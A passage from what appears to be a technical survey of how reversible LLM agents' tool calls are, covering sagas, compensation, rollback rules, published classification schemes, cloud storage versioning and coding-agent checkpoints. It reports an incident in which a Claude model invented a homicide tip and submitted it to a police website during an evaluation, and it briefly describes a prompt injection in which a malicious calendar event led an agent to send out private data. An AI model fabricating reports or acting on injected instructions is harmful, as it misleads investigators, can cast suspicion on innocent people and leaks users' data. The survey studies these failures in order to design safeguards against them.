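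The two cases differ because the later customers' programs in the first did the same thing whether or not T had run, while the program in the second branched on a result of T. Agents often branch on what they read, so several agents sharing an environment will produce many cases of the second type. An application can still settle for a weaker requirement, such as no overbooked flights and a refund for everyone who cancelled. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory, describes many competing formalisms and no accepted standard.

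Careful design can prevent some of these problems. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a saga that withdraws money from one account in its first step and deposits it in another in its third. If the program keeps the amount in a local variable between those steps, an audit run at that point will find money missing. They recommend recording the amount in the database as funds in transit, so that the audit can count it. An agent that cancels one hotel before booking another can create a similar problem. If the plan exists only in the agent's context, a colleague who checks the booking system will see that the traveller has no hotel.

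### Compensations that fail

A compensation is itself a call that can fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem consider one that tries to read a missing file or contains a bug. Running it again would produce the same error, so the system can neither complete the saga nor abort it. They suggest that the programmer supply an alternative compensation that reaches the same result by another method, or that a person repair the faulty one while the saga waits. They admit that relying on a person is inelegant but consider it practical, because the waiting saga holds no locks and so does not delay anyone else's work.

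Network failures can make it unclear whether a compensation worked. If an agent requests a refund and the connection drops, repeating the request might produce a second refund. Gray's remedy is to make undo operations idempotent, usually by attaching a version or sequence number that the receiver checks. A harness can do the same if the outside service accepts such a number.

The cost of a compensation should include the risk that it fails. Suppose the €100 cancellation in the example works 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise the traveller misses the deadline and loses the full €400 fare. The expected cost of backing out is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 400 = €115.

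### Sagas in language-model agents

Several recent systems apply these ideas to agents, and *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) generates the compensating actions when it constructs a workflow, and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. Garcia-Molina and Salem relied on programmers to write each compensation, whereas SagaLLM uses logic generated by a language model. This makes sagas possible for tasks that no programmer foresaw, but an error in a compensation may go unnoticed until the compensation is needed.

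STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies undo and retry to cloud operations. It divides repair work into bounded transactions and saves a checkpoint for each, while an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken. The system scores the severity of the situation to determine whether to commit a transaction or revert it, so it can undo a repair that makes things worse before trying another. Much of this is closer to exact undo than to compensation, since an operator can often set a cloud service's configuration back to its old values. However, reverting a bad repair does not make up for the requests that failed while it was in place.

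Kang and colleagues object that in both systems people can inspect the recovery only after the agent has acted. Their own system searches for a recovery path before the call and gives a compensable step a lower score the greater the expected loss. They also tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM's registry of compensations on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The adaptation raised the mean task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of six models and three domains, and four of those seven were in the airline domain. The two models that scored highest on the airline tasks when unguarded did worse with the adaptation in all three domains, and their retail scores fell by about half.

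These results are weak evidence about whether sagas prevent harm, because the adaptation is not a validated copy of SagaLLM and the score measures whether the agent completed the task. An agent that leaves a wrong booking in place and one that cancels it and stops might both score zero.

### Where to roll back when the user changes the request

Zhai and colleagues use compensation for a different purpose, which is to adapt to a new instruction that arrives while the agent is working. They write the cost of adapting as

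AdaptCost = C_comp + C_waste

where C_comp is the cost of the compensating actions and C_waste is the cost of the completed steps that the agent discards. Under the paper's cost proposition, described earlier, the agent cannot avoid C_comp once a compensable action conflicts with the new request.

The agent can still choose how far back to go. The paper's rule, earliest-conflict rollback, works as follows:

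1. Go through the actions so far from the beginning, and ask a model whether each compensable or irreversible one is compatible with the new request.
2. Stop at the first that is not, and call its position i.
3. Reverse or compensate for action i and everything after it.
4. Cut the context back to step i − 1 and plan the rest again.

This is optimal because going back less far leaves the conflict in place, while going back further can only add compensations and discarded work.

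However, the proof compares only rollback points, so it leaves out the option of compensating for the conflicting action and keeping later actions that are still valid. Suppose an agent books a hotel and then a flight, and the user asks for a different hotel in the same city. The rule cancels both bookings, unnecessarily paying the €100 flight fee, and then books the same flight again. Selective undo was designed to solve this problem in shared editors. The published algorithm also processes the actions from earliest to latest, whereas a saga starts with the latest. If one step created a folder and the next put a file in it, removing the folder first may fail or may delete the file before the step that added it is reversed.

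The experiments mentioned earlier used StreamBench, the researchers' own benchmark of event planning, travel and report-writing tasks. The researchers ran each of seven policies 144 times with DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 1,008 runs. The table shows five of the policies, with quality on the same scale of 1 to 5.

| Policy | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told of the revision at the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
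| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Add the new instruction and continue | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The rollback rule nearly matched a full restart on quality, with a difference small enough to be due to chance, and discarded about one-fifteenth as many steps. But it used 17 per cent more tokens, so it did not save computation.

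The benchmark's design accounts for most of the gap in discarded steps. Each task begins with eight read-only or reversible steps, and the first compensable action comes ninth. The new instruction arrives immediately after that action and always contradicts it. The rule therefore discards one step, while a full restart discards at least nine. Because no other compensable action comes between the conflicting one and the new instruction, the main experiment cannot measure the loss from cancelling bookings that were still valid.

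The quality result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, a full restart scored 2.48, and ignoring the user's new instruction scored 2.08. Zhai and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the model's ability to replan after a compensation. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better.

### Does the share of reversible tools bound the cost?

The same paper also proposes a way to estimate, before the agent starts, how many of its actions will have unavoidable costs. It defines ρ as the share of a task's available tools that are read-only or reversible, and states that in a run of n actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ρ)n. If three-quarters of the tools are compensable or irreversible, at least three-quarters of the actions should, on average, have unavoidable costs.

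This doesn't follow, because ρ counts tools, while the work a revision requires depends on the calls the agent has made. The bound would hold if the agent used every tool equally often and every compensable or irreversible call conflicted with the new request. The paper's case study, in which a dinner became a barbecue, contradicts the bound. ρ was 0.25 and the agent took nine actions before the revision, so the bound implies that at least 6.75 compensable or irreversible actions conflicted with the new request, but only one did. All the tasks put eight steps that needed no compensation before the first compensable one, so this result wasn't due to chance.

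The figure can also mislead in the other direction. An agent with ten tools, only one of which sends email, has a ρ of 0.9. If nine in ten of its calls send email, the bound of one costly action in ten may be true but badly understates the exposure. A better estimate multiplies the number of calls by the share that are compensable or irreversible and by the chance that such a call will conflict with a later change.

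StreamBench's results by ρ don't reliably support the claim. Under the rollback rule, quality fell from 3.70 when all the tools were read-only or reversible to 2.92 when a quarter were, which fits the general idea. But the breakdown is inconsistent with the main results. The policy of adding the instruction and continuing scored 2.78 at one level of ρ and higher at the other three, so its overall average should be above 2.78, but the reported average is 2.78.

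The timing of an agent's compensable and irreversible actions is a better guide to how much work a new instruction will discard than the number of tools that perform them. In a further test with a scripted stand-in for the model, Zhai and colleagues varied when the new instruction arrived. When it came before any compensable or irreversible action, neither the rollback rule nor a full restart discarded any work. When it came after all of them, the rule discarded 2.10 steps on average and a full restart discarded 7.67. An agent with many compensable tools can therefore lose little work when redirected if it searches and drafts first and books only after the user has settled on a plan.

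## Partial mitigation, and effects with no remedy

Even if nobody has agreed to accept the result of a remedy, the best available action may leave people better off than doing nothing. This is partial mitigation, which differs from having no remedy only if it materially reduces the harm.

"Materially" can be expressed as a rough calculation. Suppose that doing nothing leaves a harm H, while the best available action leaves a smaller harm H′ and costs k. The action is worth taking when

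H − H′ > k

Judging whether a remedy achieves much requires some estimate of the harm, so the classification depends on how large the harm is. Checking whether an action can be undone exactly does not require that estimate.

It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Waghmare and Sufi require the principal to accept the remaining difference, while Zhai and colleagues ask whether the result is acceptable under the user's revised instructions. Either rule would let a company accept a loss that falls on its customers. If an agent cancels a customer's order by mistake and the company re-enters it with a later delivery date, the company may accept the result even though the customer does not. Whoever classifies the action should therefore state whose acceptance they are assuming.

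### Corrections, passwords, backups and payments

Suppose an agent tells a customer that a sofa will arrive on Tuesday when it is due on Thursday. If the agent corrects the mistake ten minutes later, the customer only has to read another message. By Tuesday evening, the customer has already taken the day off work, and a correction fixes the false belief but can't give back the day, though the customer might accept payment for it. A correction is therefore less effective once the reader has acted on the mistake, and the sender usually can't tell when that happens. A follow-up message can even make matters worse. If an agent sends a confidential spreadsheet to 5,000 people, asking them all to delete it will alert those who hadn't opened it.

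A leaked password is often easier to deal with. If an agent posts a server's password in a public channel, changing the password makes the old one useless, even though people may still remember it. If the access logs show that nobody used it in the meantime, the owner can reasonably accept the result as equivalent, so the post was compensable. If someone logged in and copied files, the new password prevents further access but does not remove the copies. Changing a password also fails when the password protects something the owner no longer controls. If outsiders already hold a copy of an encrypted archive, anyone who read the post can still open that copy with the old password, even after the owner re-encrypts their own.

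Waghmare and Sufi would put the post in their least recoverable class even if the owner changed the password within a minute, because the agent delivered content to outsiders. Their rule is sensible for deciding whether to ask a person first, but it overstates the lasting damage.

How well a backup compensates for a deleted database depends on the backup's age. Restoring a week-old backup recovers everything except the last week's changes. Many companies decide in advance how much recent data they can accept losing, which is called a recovery point objective. If the limit is 24 hours, restoring last night's backup meets the agreed standard, so the deletion is compensable. Restoring the week-old backup is only partial mitigation. Staff may be able to re-enter missing orders from emails and receipts, which could bring the result up to the standard but would take more work.

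A company can dispute some payments but not recall them. Suppose an agent pays €400 by card to the wrong supplier. Disputing the charge takes €25 of staff time and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The expected loss falls from €400 to 0.7 × 400 + 25 = €305, so the dispute is worth filing, although in each case the company recovers either the full €400 or nothing. If disputes succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the expected loss would be €45 and most people would call the payment compensable. The designer of a harness has to choose a cut-off between these two success rates, because there is no natural one. A successful dispute may also just move the loss to a supplier who shipped the goods in good faith.

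### Why disclosure is the clearest irreversible effect

Deleting a sent message removes the sender's copy and sometimes the recipient's, but not copies that people have made or passed on. People who have read the message also cannot forget it on request, even if they are fully cooperative. The sender has no authority over what recipients remember, keep or share, and no reliable way to check that a recipient who promised to delete a file did so.

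Preparation doesn't help much either. A backup made beforehand can turn a deletion into a reversible call, but it can't make a reader forget what they have read. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an operator may lower a tool's class by documenting a reason, such as a saved copy of a private file, but may not lower the class of a disclosure as long as it remains one. Expiring links and a delay before an email leaves the outbox can prevent a disclosure, but only until somebody reads the content.

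The dispute over whether a sent email is compensable partly reflects a difference between false and true information. A reader who receives a wrong date can replace it with the right one and may end up close to where they would have been. A correction cannot help when an email discloses a colleague's diagnosis, because the information was accurate.

Personal data are harder to deal with than passwords for a similar reason. A bank can issue a new card number, but nobody can issue a new date of birth or medical history. Suppose an agent sends a table of names, card numbers and diagnoses to the wrong address. Replacing the cards deals with the card numbers. Asking the recipient to delete the table may help a great deal if the recipient is a known business partner. If the agent instead published the table and strangers copied it, there is no remedy for the diagnoses. A single call can have effects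 in several classes, and Waghmare and Sufi classify it by its worst effect.

Time may reduce harm that no action can reduce. For example, a leaked launch date is worthless after the launch. The leak is still not recoverable, since nobody can bring the launch forward just to make the leak harmless.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which begins "I may have information regarding this case" and mentions someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description of the perpetrator. The model's instructions prohibited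 logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

Submitting a tip adds a record and destroys nothing, and any harm comes from what investigators do after reading it. An instruction against destructive submissions was therefore a poor safeguard against a false tip.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

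The spam mark prevented the most serious harm. The tip did not reach investigators, so no detective spent time on it and nobody came under suspicion because of it. But the false record remained in the system, and nobody could tell from the mark that the account was invented. The mark may also have delayed the discovery, since the police had no reason to look at the tip.

The reports differ on what went to spam. Novaknown reports that the tip entered police records and that its notification email went to spam. If the record had no mark, a detective who later reviewed every tip in the case might have thought this one was genuine. Fortune's version is more reliable because it draws on a police statement.

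The spam mark was also luck, since neither Anthropic nor the model caused it. Waghmare and Sufi assume that a call succeeds, which here means that investigators receive the tip. A retraction within the hour would then have repaired nearly all the damage, because investigators can disregard a statement they know to be false, but one after 81 days could not have returned the time they had spent on the tip or undone an interview with an innocent person. The call therefore fits best under partial mitigation, because a retraction would have been less effective the later it came.

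Anthropic's notice gave the police grounds to disregard the record permanently, which the spam mark could not do. It still falls short of compensation, because there is no sign that the police accepted the result. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which is consistent with the police account. The company also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it was modifying its training. These steps may prevent further false tips but don't remedy this one.

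### Impossible, too costly, or impossible for this principal

People call an effect irreversible in at least three different situations:

- **Impossible:** nobody can remedy it at any price. What a reader has learned is the main example.
- **Too costly:** someone could remedy it, but the cost would exceed the harm removed.
- **Impossible for this principal:** a remedy exists, but only someone else can carry it out.

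Settled payments usually count as irreversible. The payer can't take the money back, but the payee can return it with a new payment.

Published definitions of "irreversible" rely heavily on such cases. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that supervises agents working through the screens of ordinary applications. Its examples of irreversible actions are deleting account archives and completing financial settlements. Zhai and colleagues give a settled transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* gives sending an email, posting to a public channel, issuing a blockchain transaction and deleting a file from a remote store.

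Another party could help remedy the three payments in these eight examples and, if the operator kept backups, the deletions of the account archives and the remote file. Only the two messages and the deletion of the unique data are nearly impossible for anyone to remedy, and a recovery firm can sometimes retrieve deleted data from a disk. The eight examples are not a sample of real calls, but they suggest that "irreversible" usually means that the principal has no practical remedy, not that no remedy exists.

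Whether a remedy is too costly depends on how much the owner values what was lost. Suppose a recovery firm charges €1,500 to retrieve deleted photographs. A shop that can photograph its products again for €300 would treat the deletion as final, but someone who has lost the only pictures of a dead parent might pay.

Zhai and colleagues combine two of these situations in one class. They define an action as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive", and conclude that no plan can then fully satisfy a conflicting request. That conclusion follows only if no compensation exists. If compensation exists at a very high cost, the user may decide to accept that cost and go ahead with the request.

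The distinction also affects how to handle a call. If nobody can remedy the effect, the only safeguard is to check before the call. If the remedy is expensive, the user can weigh its price against the benefit of the call. If another party controls the remedy, the agent needs to know whom to ask and how long the option lasts, since operators usually delete old backups on a schedule. An agent that reports a deletion as irreversible and moves on may miss the chance to restore the data before the backup is deleted.

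### How published schemes draw the lines

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held a workshop on classifying agent tools with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, released that August, lists seven approaches that participants raised. The risk-based approach considers reversibility, the severity of possible harms, and whether effects linger. The summary also presents two example taxonomies. One classifies tools by what they do, and the other by whether they can read or write and in what environment. Neither taxonomy distinguishes reversible changes from irreversible ones.

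Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sorts actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) classifies the operations used to repair systems made of many small online services. POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues described earlier, rejects any call whose reversibility score is too low.

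| Scheme | Classes or measure | A mistaken message | Where partial mitigation goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Idempotent, reversible, compensable, irreversible | Compensable | Compensable if the new request tolerates the result, otherwise irreversible |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R0 no effect, R1 restorable, R2 compensable, R3 hard to recover, R4 irreversible | R4 | Split between R3 and R4 |
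| POLAR | A score with a threshold | Depends on the score | No separate class |
| Yang and colleagues | Reversible, compensatable, irreversible | Compensatable | Mostly compensatable |
| *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* | Reversible, irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible, together with compensation |
| Tallam | Compensable, partially compensable, non-compensable | Non-compensable | Partially compensable |
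| *Rebooting Microreboot* | Reversible, compensatable, irreversible | Outside its scope | No separate class |

Of the five schemes that classify a mistaken message, two treat it as compensable and three put it in their least recoverable class. The same agent could therefore send an email freely in one harness and need approval to send it in another.

Counting partial mitigation as compensation makes recovery look better than it is. TaskVM can send a cancellation note after a mistaken notification, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such actions do not guarantee a full rollback. The interface also affects how much people trust the agent. In a study with 37 participants, the researchers replayed the same execution outcomes through TaskVM and a conversational interface, and participants reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM. Undoing an action may fail even if the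 action is labelled "reversible". In the automated tests, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in only four of six applicable trials, though two other agent designs restored it in none of their eight.

Counting partly mitigable actions as irreversible has a different drawback. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* warns that people who must approve every irreversible call end up approving without proper checks. Its two-way split makes this more likely, because booking a flight with a €100 cancellation fee requires the same kind of approval as publishing medical records. The paper proposes verifying an agent's packaged instructions in advance so that fewer calls need a person's approval, but that person still isn't told which of the remaining calls have a usable remedy.

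Waghmare and Sufi's five classes separate more cases but still leave gaps. Suppose an agent deletes data and the principal can restore a week-old backup without help, but nobody has agreed to lose the week's data. The deletion isn't R2, which requires that agreement, and it doesn't fit R3 well, because recovery needs neither another person nor unbounded effort. It therefore falls into R4, along with deletions that have no backup. R4 is also the default for any call that the classifier does not recognise, so the label may mean only that nobody has shown the call to be recoverable.

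Tallam's scheme is the only one of the seven with a class for partial remedies, but it describes full compensation unusually strictly, as an inverse operation that restores the external state. That is closer to exact undo. An action remedied by a refund minus a fee would therefore probably count as partially compensable, as would one whose remedy nobody has accepted. Tallam requires explicit authorisation only for non-compensable actions, so a partially compensable action could proceed without it even if the remedy removed only a small part of the harm.

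*Rebooting Microreboot* excludes irreversible actions from its default set of operations. Of the remaining operations, adding servers has an automatic inverse, while diverting traffic from a server must come with a step that restores the traffic. Excluding irreversible actions is practical for a fixed list of repair operations but not for a general-purpose agent, which often has to send messages and make payments to be useful.

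The "idempotent" label in Zhai and colleagues' scheme, noted earlier as inaccurate, reflects a flaw in the formal definition. The class is for actions that change nothing, but the condition for membership is

exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a)

Deleting a file meets this condition because deleting it again changes nothing further, but the first deletion may have destroyed the only copy. A call that meets the condition is safe to repeat, which is useful after a lost connection, but it may not have been safe to make the first time. For an action that changes nothing, the condition should be exec(a) ≡ id.

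The error would matter if a harness used the published formula to assign classes. The rollback algorithm checks only compensable and irreversible actions for conflicts, so if the user asked for the file back, it would skip the deletion and continue without restoring the file. The paper's experiments would not reveal this because the simulated tools had preassigned classes.

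## Why the same tool call can fall into different classes

Zhai and colleagues could give each of their simulated tools one fixed class because they had built the tools themselves. With real tools, the remedy for a call depends on its arguments, the state of the system when it runs, the account used to make it, how soon someone notices a mistake, and who has seen the result. If changing any one of these changes the best available remedy, the call can't be classified by the tool's name alone.

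### Arguments, state, rights, time and observers

The same database tool can run a harmless query or a mass deletion. The harness can inspect the query, but Waghmare and Sufi reject the rule that a query beginning with SELECT only reads data, because such a query can call a function that changes data. Their classifier starts with the class of the tool's broadest effect and lowers it only if the arguments match a narrow, listed form. The version they tested had 58 rules for lowering the class for 40 tools.

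Arguments that change a call's class are easy to miss. During a review of the classes, an AI assistant suggested "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that writes the output to a file. A single flag can also make a reversible call irreversible. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, stores passwords and keys as "secrets". According to AWS's *delete-secret* documentation, a deleted secret can be restored for 30 days by default, and the caller can shorten this to as little as 7 days. If the caller adds the flag `--force-delete-without-recovery`, the secret can't be restored.

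A tool call's outcome depends on the current state, even when the arguments are identical. Google Cloud's *Object Versioning* describes two protections for files in a storage "bucket". Versioning keeps the old version when someone replaces or deletes a file, and soft delete keeps removed data offline for a set period. Replacing a file destroys its old contents if both protections are off, leaves an offline copy if only soft delete is on, and leaves a readable older version if versioning is on. The harness therefore has to look up the bucket's settings to classify the call.

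The class can also depend on the combination of state and arguments. With versioning on and soft delete off, a request to delete a file keeps the old version unless the request specifies the live version's number. The contents are then lost, so an agent that includes the number to be precise would do more damage.

Restoring the two kinds of saved copy requires different rights. An account that can read the older version and write to the bucket can copy the old contents back. Restoring a soft-deleted file requires additional permissions, which the Storage Admin role includes. As with the shared folder described earlier, this kind of deletion is reversible under an administrator's account but not under an ordinary one. Giving an agent more rights lets it reverse more of its mistakes but also make worse ones.

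Time can also change the class without any further call, as with the hotel booking that stopped being compensable at noon. A file in a trash folder that empties after 30 days is restorable on day 29 but may be gone on day 31, so someone has to notice the mistake before the window closes. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, the chance of noticing too late is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, with a 30-day window and e⁻⁰·⁷, or about 50 per cent, with a 7-day window. Some mistakes take much longer to notice. Anthropic found the false police tip described earlier 72 days after its model submitted it, six weeks after a 30-day window would have closed. A harness should therefore store an expiry date with the class. AWS makes this easy for secrets by returning the deletion date in its response.

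Suppose an agent posts a confidential price list in a channel whose only member is the account's owner. Deleting the post undoes the call. Once ten customers have joined the channel, the same call discloses the prices to them. If new members can read old messages, a post made while the owner was alone may disclose the prices later, unless the owner deletes it before anyone joins. A harness can check the membership list just before posting, but it usually can't find out who has read a message.

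### Closing a browser tab

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much these circumstances matter for one ordinary action, closing a browser tab that contains a half-written draft. They built a local web form in five versions:

- a plain text box that saved nothing
- a text box that saved to session storage, which belongs to a single tab
- a text box that saved every change to local storage, which outlasts the tab
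- a text box that saved only the first edit to local storage
- a rich-text editor that saved nothing

They closed the tab in Chromium 158, Firefox 160 and Safari 18.5, then tried to recover the draft by reopening the page's address or by using the browser's function for restoring a closed tab.

| Editor | Address opened again, all three browsers | Tab restored, Chromium and Firefox | Tab restored, Safari |
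|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Nothing | Exact draft | Nothing |
| Text box with session storage | Nothing | Exact draft | Nothing |
| Text box that saves every change | Exact draft | Exact draft | Exact draft |
| Text box that saves only the first edit | Earlier draft | Exact draft | Earlier draft |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the definitions used here, closing the tab was reversible in every browser if the page saved each change. If the page had saved only the first edit, restoring the tab in Safari recovered an earlier draft, which is partial mitigation. Neither restoring the tab nor reopening the address recovered anything from the unsaved rich-text editor. In Firefox, an agent that reopened the address would find an empty text box and might report the draft lost, although restoring the tab would have recovered it.

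Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile recovered only the text that the page had saved in local storage. With a separate profile, all four kinds of text box were empty after the restart. The researchers did not test restarts in Safari.

One registry that assigns each tool a class lists closing a tab as "hard to recover". That is too cautious for a tab with a draft that saved every change, and probably too lenient for one with an unsaved rich-text draft. No single label would fit every case.

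The results do not establish that Safari is worse at recovering drafts in general, because the browsers were tested differently. Chromium and Firefox ran under automated control without a visible window, while the Safari tests used the ordinary desktop menus. Each condition used just two short drafts. Repeated tests gave the same results, but other pages might behave differently. The study also did not test recovery after a crash or drafts saved on a server, which many web editors rely on. An empty text box shows only that the method failed, as traces of the draft might remain on the disk.

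### Steps that are reversible alone but not together

Switching off versioning is reversible, and so is overwriting a file while versioning is on. Doing one after the other can still destroy the old contents. To see why, write the state of a bucket as (v, f, H), where v is the versioning setting, f is the file's current contents and H is the set of older versions. Assume that soft delete is off. Let D switch off versioning and let W overwrite the file with new contents g:

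- D(on, f, H) = (off, f, H)
- W(on, f, H) = (on, g, H ∪ {f})
- W(off, f, H) = (off, g, H)

The starting state is (on, f, ∅), meaning that versioning is on, the object's current contents are f, and the set of older versions, H, is empty. D switches versioning off, and W overwrites f with g. After D alone, any account with permission to update the bucket can turn versioning back on, as Google Cloud's *Use Object Versioning* explains. After W alone, f is in H and the user can copy it back. W followed by D gives (off, g, {f}), and f survives because switching off versioning leaves existing versions in place. But D followed by W gives (off, g, ∅), so f no longer exists anywhere, and switching versioning back on does not recover it.

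This is consistent with the definition of an inverse. If every step has an exact inverse from the state in which it runs, and nothing interferes with those inverses, running the inverses in reverse order restores the starting state. Here W has no inverse from (off, f, ∅). A harness that checks calls one at a time can therefore catch the overwrite if it reads the versioning setting immediately before the call. It will miss the problem if it relies on a stored label for "overwrite", or if it classifies a whole plan against the state before the first step, as a person may do when approving a list of steps at once.

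A harness that checks the current state still classifies D as reversible and lets it through. After D runs, every overwrite in the bucket destroys data, including overwrites by colleagues and programs whose calls don't pass through the agent's harness. Elastic's *AWS S3 Object Versioning Suspended* (2024), a rule for detecting attacks on Amazon's storage service S3, flags switching off versioning as suspicious in itself because an attacker may be trying to prevent recovery. The simplest precaution is to deny the agent permission to change bucket settings. If the agent has that permission, the harness should classify such a change by what it would make unrecoverable.

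A later call can also destroy the means of undoing an earlier one. With versioning on, an agent might overwrite a file and then delete the older version to reduce storage costs. That deletion appears to change nothing if the effect boundary includes only live files, so the boundary has to include saved copies as well.

The sequence of calls that destroys data differs between services. On Amazon S3, contents added while versioning is suspended receive the version label "null", according to AWS's *Adding objects to versioning-suspended buckets*. If the existing file has an ordinary version number, the first overwrite preserves that version, so the two-step sequence that loses data on Google's service is harmless here. A second overwrite replaces the "null" version and destroys the contents stored by the first. A rule for dangerous sequences written for one service would therefore be wrong for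 the other.

Disclosures can also result from steps that look harmless. In a post on labels for tools, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a tool for reading the calendar and a tool for running code. Reading the calendar changes nothing outside the agent's context, but it can put an attacker's instructions into that context, and the code tool can then be used to send private data out. The post concludes that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools the agent has.

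### Changing the class before the call

Because a call's class depends on circumstances, whoever deploys an agent can change the class by arranging those circumstances in advance. The most direct way is capture, or saving the state before the call. Waghmare and Sufi allow a deployment to lower a call's class to "restorable" if it declares what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The harness must confirm the capture before making the call. If the capture fails, the call returns to its original class, which is why the harness withheld the edits in the file tests where no saved copy was available.

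A capture covers only what it saves, so under the same rules, a copy of a private file can't lower the class of a call that also makes a payment, changes someone's access or triggers other software. In a simulation using recorded agent runs, only 15 of 59 calls that added text to a file met the conditions for capture. The classifier checks that the deployment has declared and confirmed the capture, but not that the copy is complete.

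*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a harness that, by default, saves the existing contents and metadata before it overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration. It links each saved copy to the tool call. The agent cannot alter these snapshots, and the user can roll back with a command. The default limits are 100 snapshots and 30 days of retention.

Fokou's principle that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible is too strong, given the limits on snapshots. After one edit, a busy agent could make 100 more in an afternoon, each reversible when made, and push out the snapshot it needs to undo the first. The principle also covers database writes, but the description of the working system mentions only files and configurations. Fokou's 280 test cases measure how well the harness blocks attacks, so they provide no evidence about how often a rollback works. Fokou acknowledges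 that snapshots cannot reverse sent emails or calls to outside services, and recommends human approval for any that are irreversible.

Another method is to hold a change back until it has been checked. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the harness can hold a file write in a memory buffer, then commit or discard it. A write is reversible if it goes through this buffer and irreversible if it bypasses it. The harness can easily classify a write by the route it used, without analysing the file system. But the buffer only protects the file until the harness commits the write. After that, undoing the write requires a saved copy. Other programs can't read the change while it is in memory, so an agent that needs to run tests on its edited code may have to commit first.

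Drafts and delayed sending do something similar for messages. If the agent can only save drafts, its own calls are reversible, and a person makes the irreversible call by pressing "send". A delay requires less work but helps only if someone checks the message before it goes out. If emails wait in the outbox for ten minutes and a reviewer checks the outbox once an hour, the reviewer will see about one in six emails before they go out.

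Soft deletion changes what the service does with the same call. Google recommends it over versioning for protection against accidental loss, and it would have saved the old contents in the example above. A drawback is that data someone meant to delete remains in storage. Soft deletion can also cause harm before the data is restored. A secret awaiting deletion on AWS is unreadable until someone restores it, so programs that need it may fail immediately. AWS suggests setting an alarm for attempts to read the secret during the recovery window, which would reveal the mistake while it is still reversible.

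### What coding agents' checkpoints leave out

Coding agents are the most familiar example of capture, since many save files automatically and offer a rewind command. The table below draws on documentation from Anthropic, GitHub and Tabnine, and on *Review and revert agent changes*, a guide for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code.

| Tool | What a restore does not reverse | Other limits |
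|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed by shell commands, most edits by subagents, files reached through symbolic or hard links | Deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the last one |
| Visual Studio Code | Terminal commands, network requests, deployments, changes to outside services | Restores only affected files in the workspace |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Files over 10 MB, files the user has edited since | Captures no files for a turn that changes more than 500 |
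| Tabnine CLI | Changes made before the first checkpoint (shell commands do not trigger one) | Cannot restore selected files only |

None of these checkpoints can recall a message or cancel a deployment. Some of the gaps also fall where recovery would be most useful. Copilot can restore the files if an agent wrongly rewrites six in one turn, but not if it rewrites 600, which is a much larger mistake. Tabnine creates no checkpoints in the mode that runs tools without asking for approval, so the user has neither human review nor saved copies.

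GitHub's page also contradicts itself. Its main text describes a rewind that restores only files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. A warning box on the same page describes a rewind that reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits and the results of shell commands, and deletes any new files. Anyone using the command or classifying Copilot's edits would need to test it on unimportant files to know which description applies.

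### Labelling every tool by its worst case

A simpler approach is to label each tool by the worst thing it can do. The harness then needs no information about the state, and an unusual argument can't change the classification. This approach would also have classified the overwrite in the versioning example as irreversible, since that is the worst case for overwriting. MCP treats unlabelled tools this way, so software should assume that a tool can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world unless its maker states otherwise.

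Labelling a tool by its worst case leads to many unnecessary approval requests. *SEP-1862*, a proposed change to MCP (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a file-management tool that must carry a "destructive" label even when it only reads. Models may also avoid the tool because of its label. Suppose an agent calls such a tool 200 times a day and four of those calls delete something. At 30 seconds each, reviewing every call takes 100 minutes, while reviewing only the deletions takes two. Over 100 minutes, a reviewer is likely to fall into the careless approval described earlier and let some of the deletions through. For a tool that runs shell commands, the worst case is always irreversible, so the label doesn't help a reviewer decide which commands to read.

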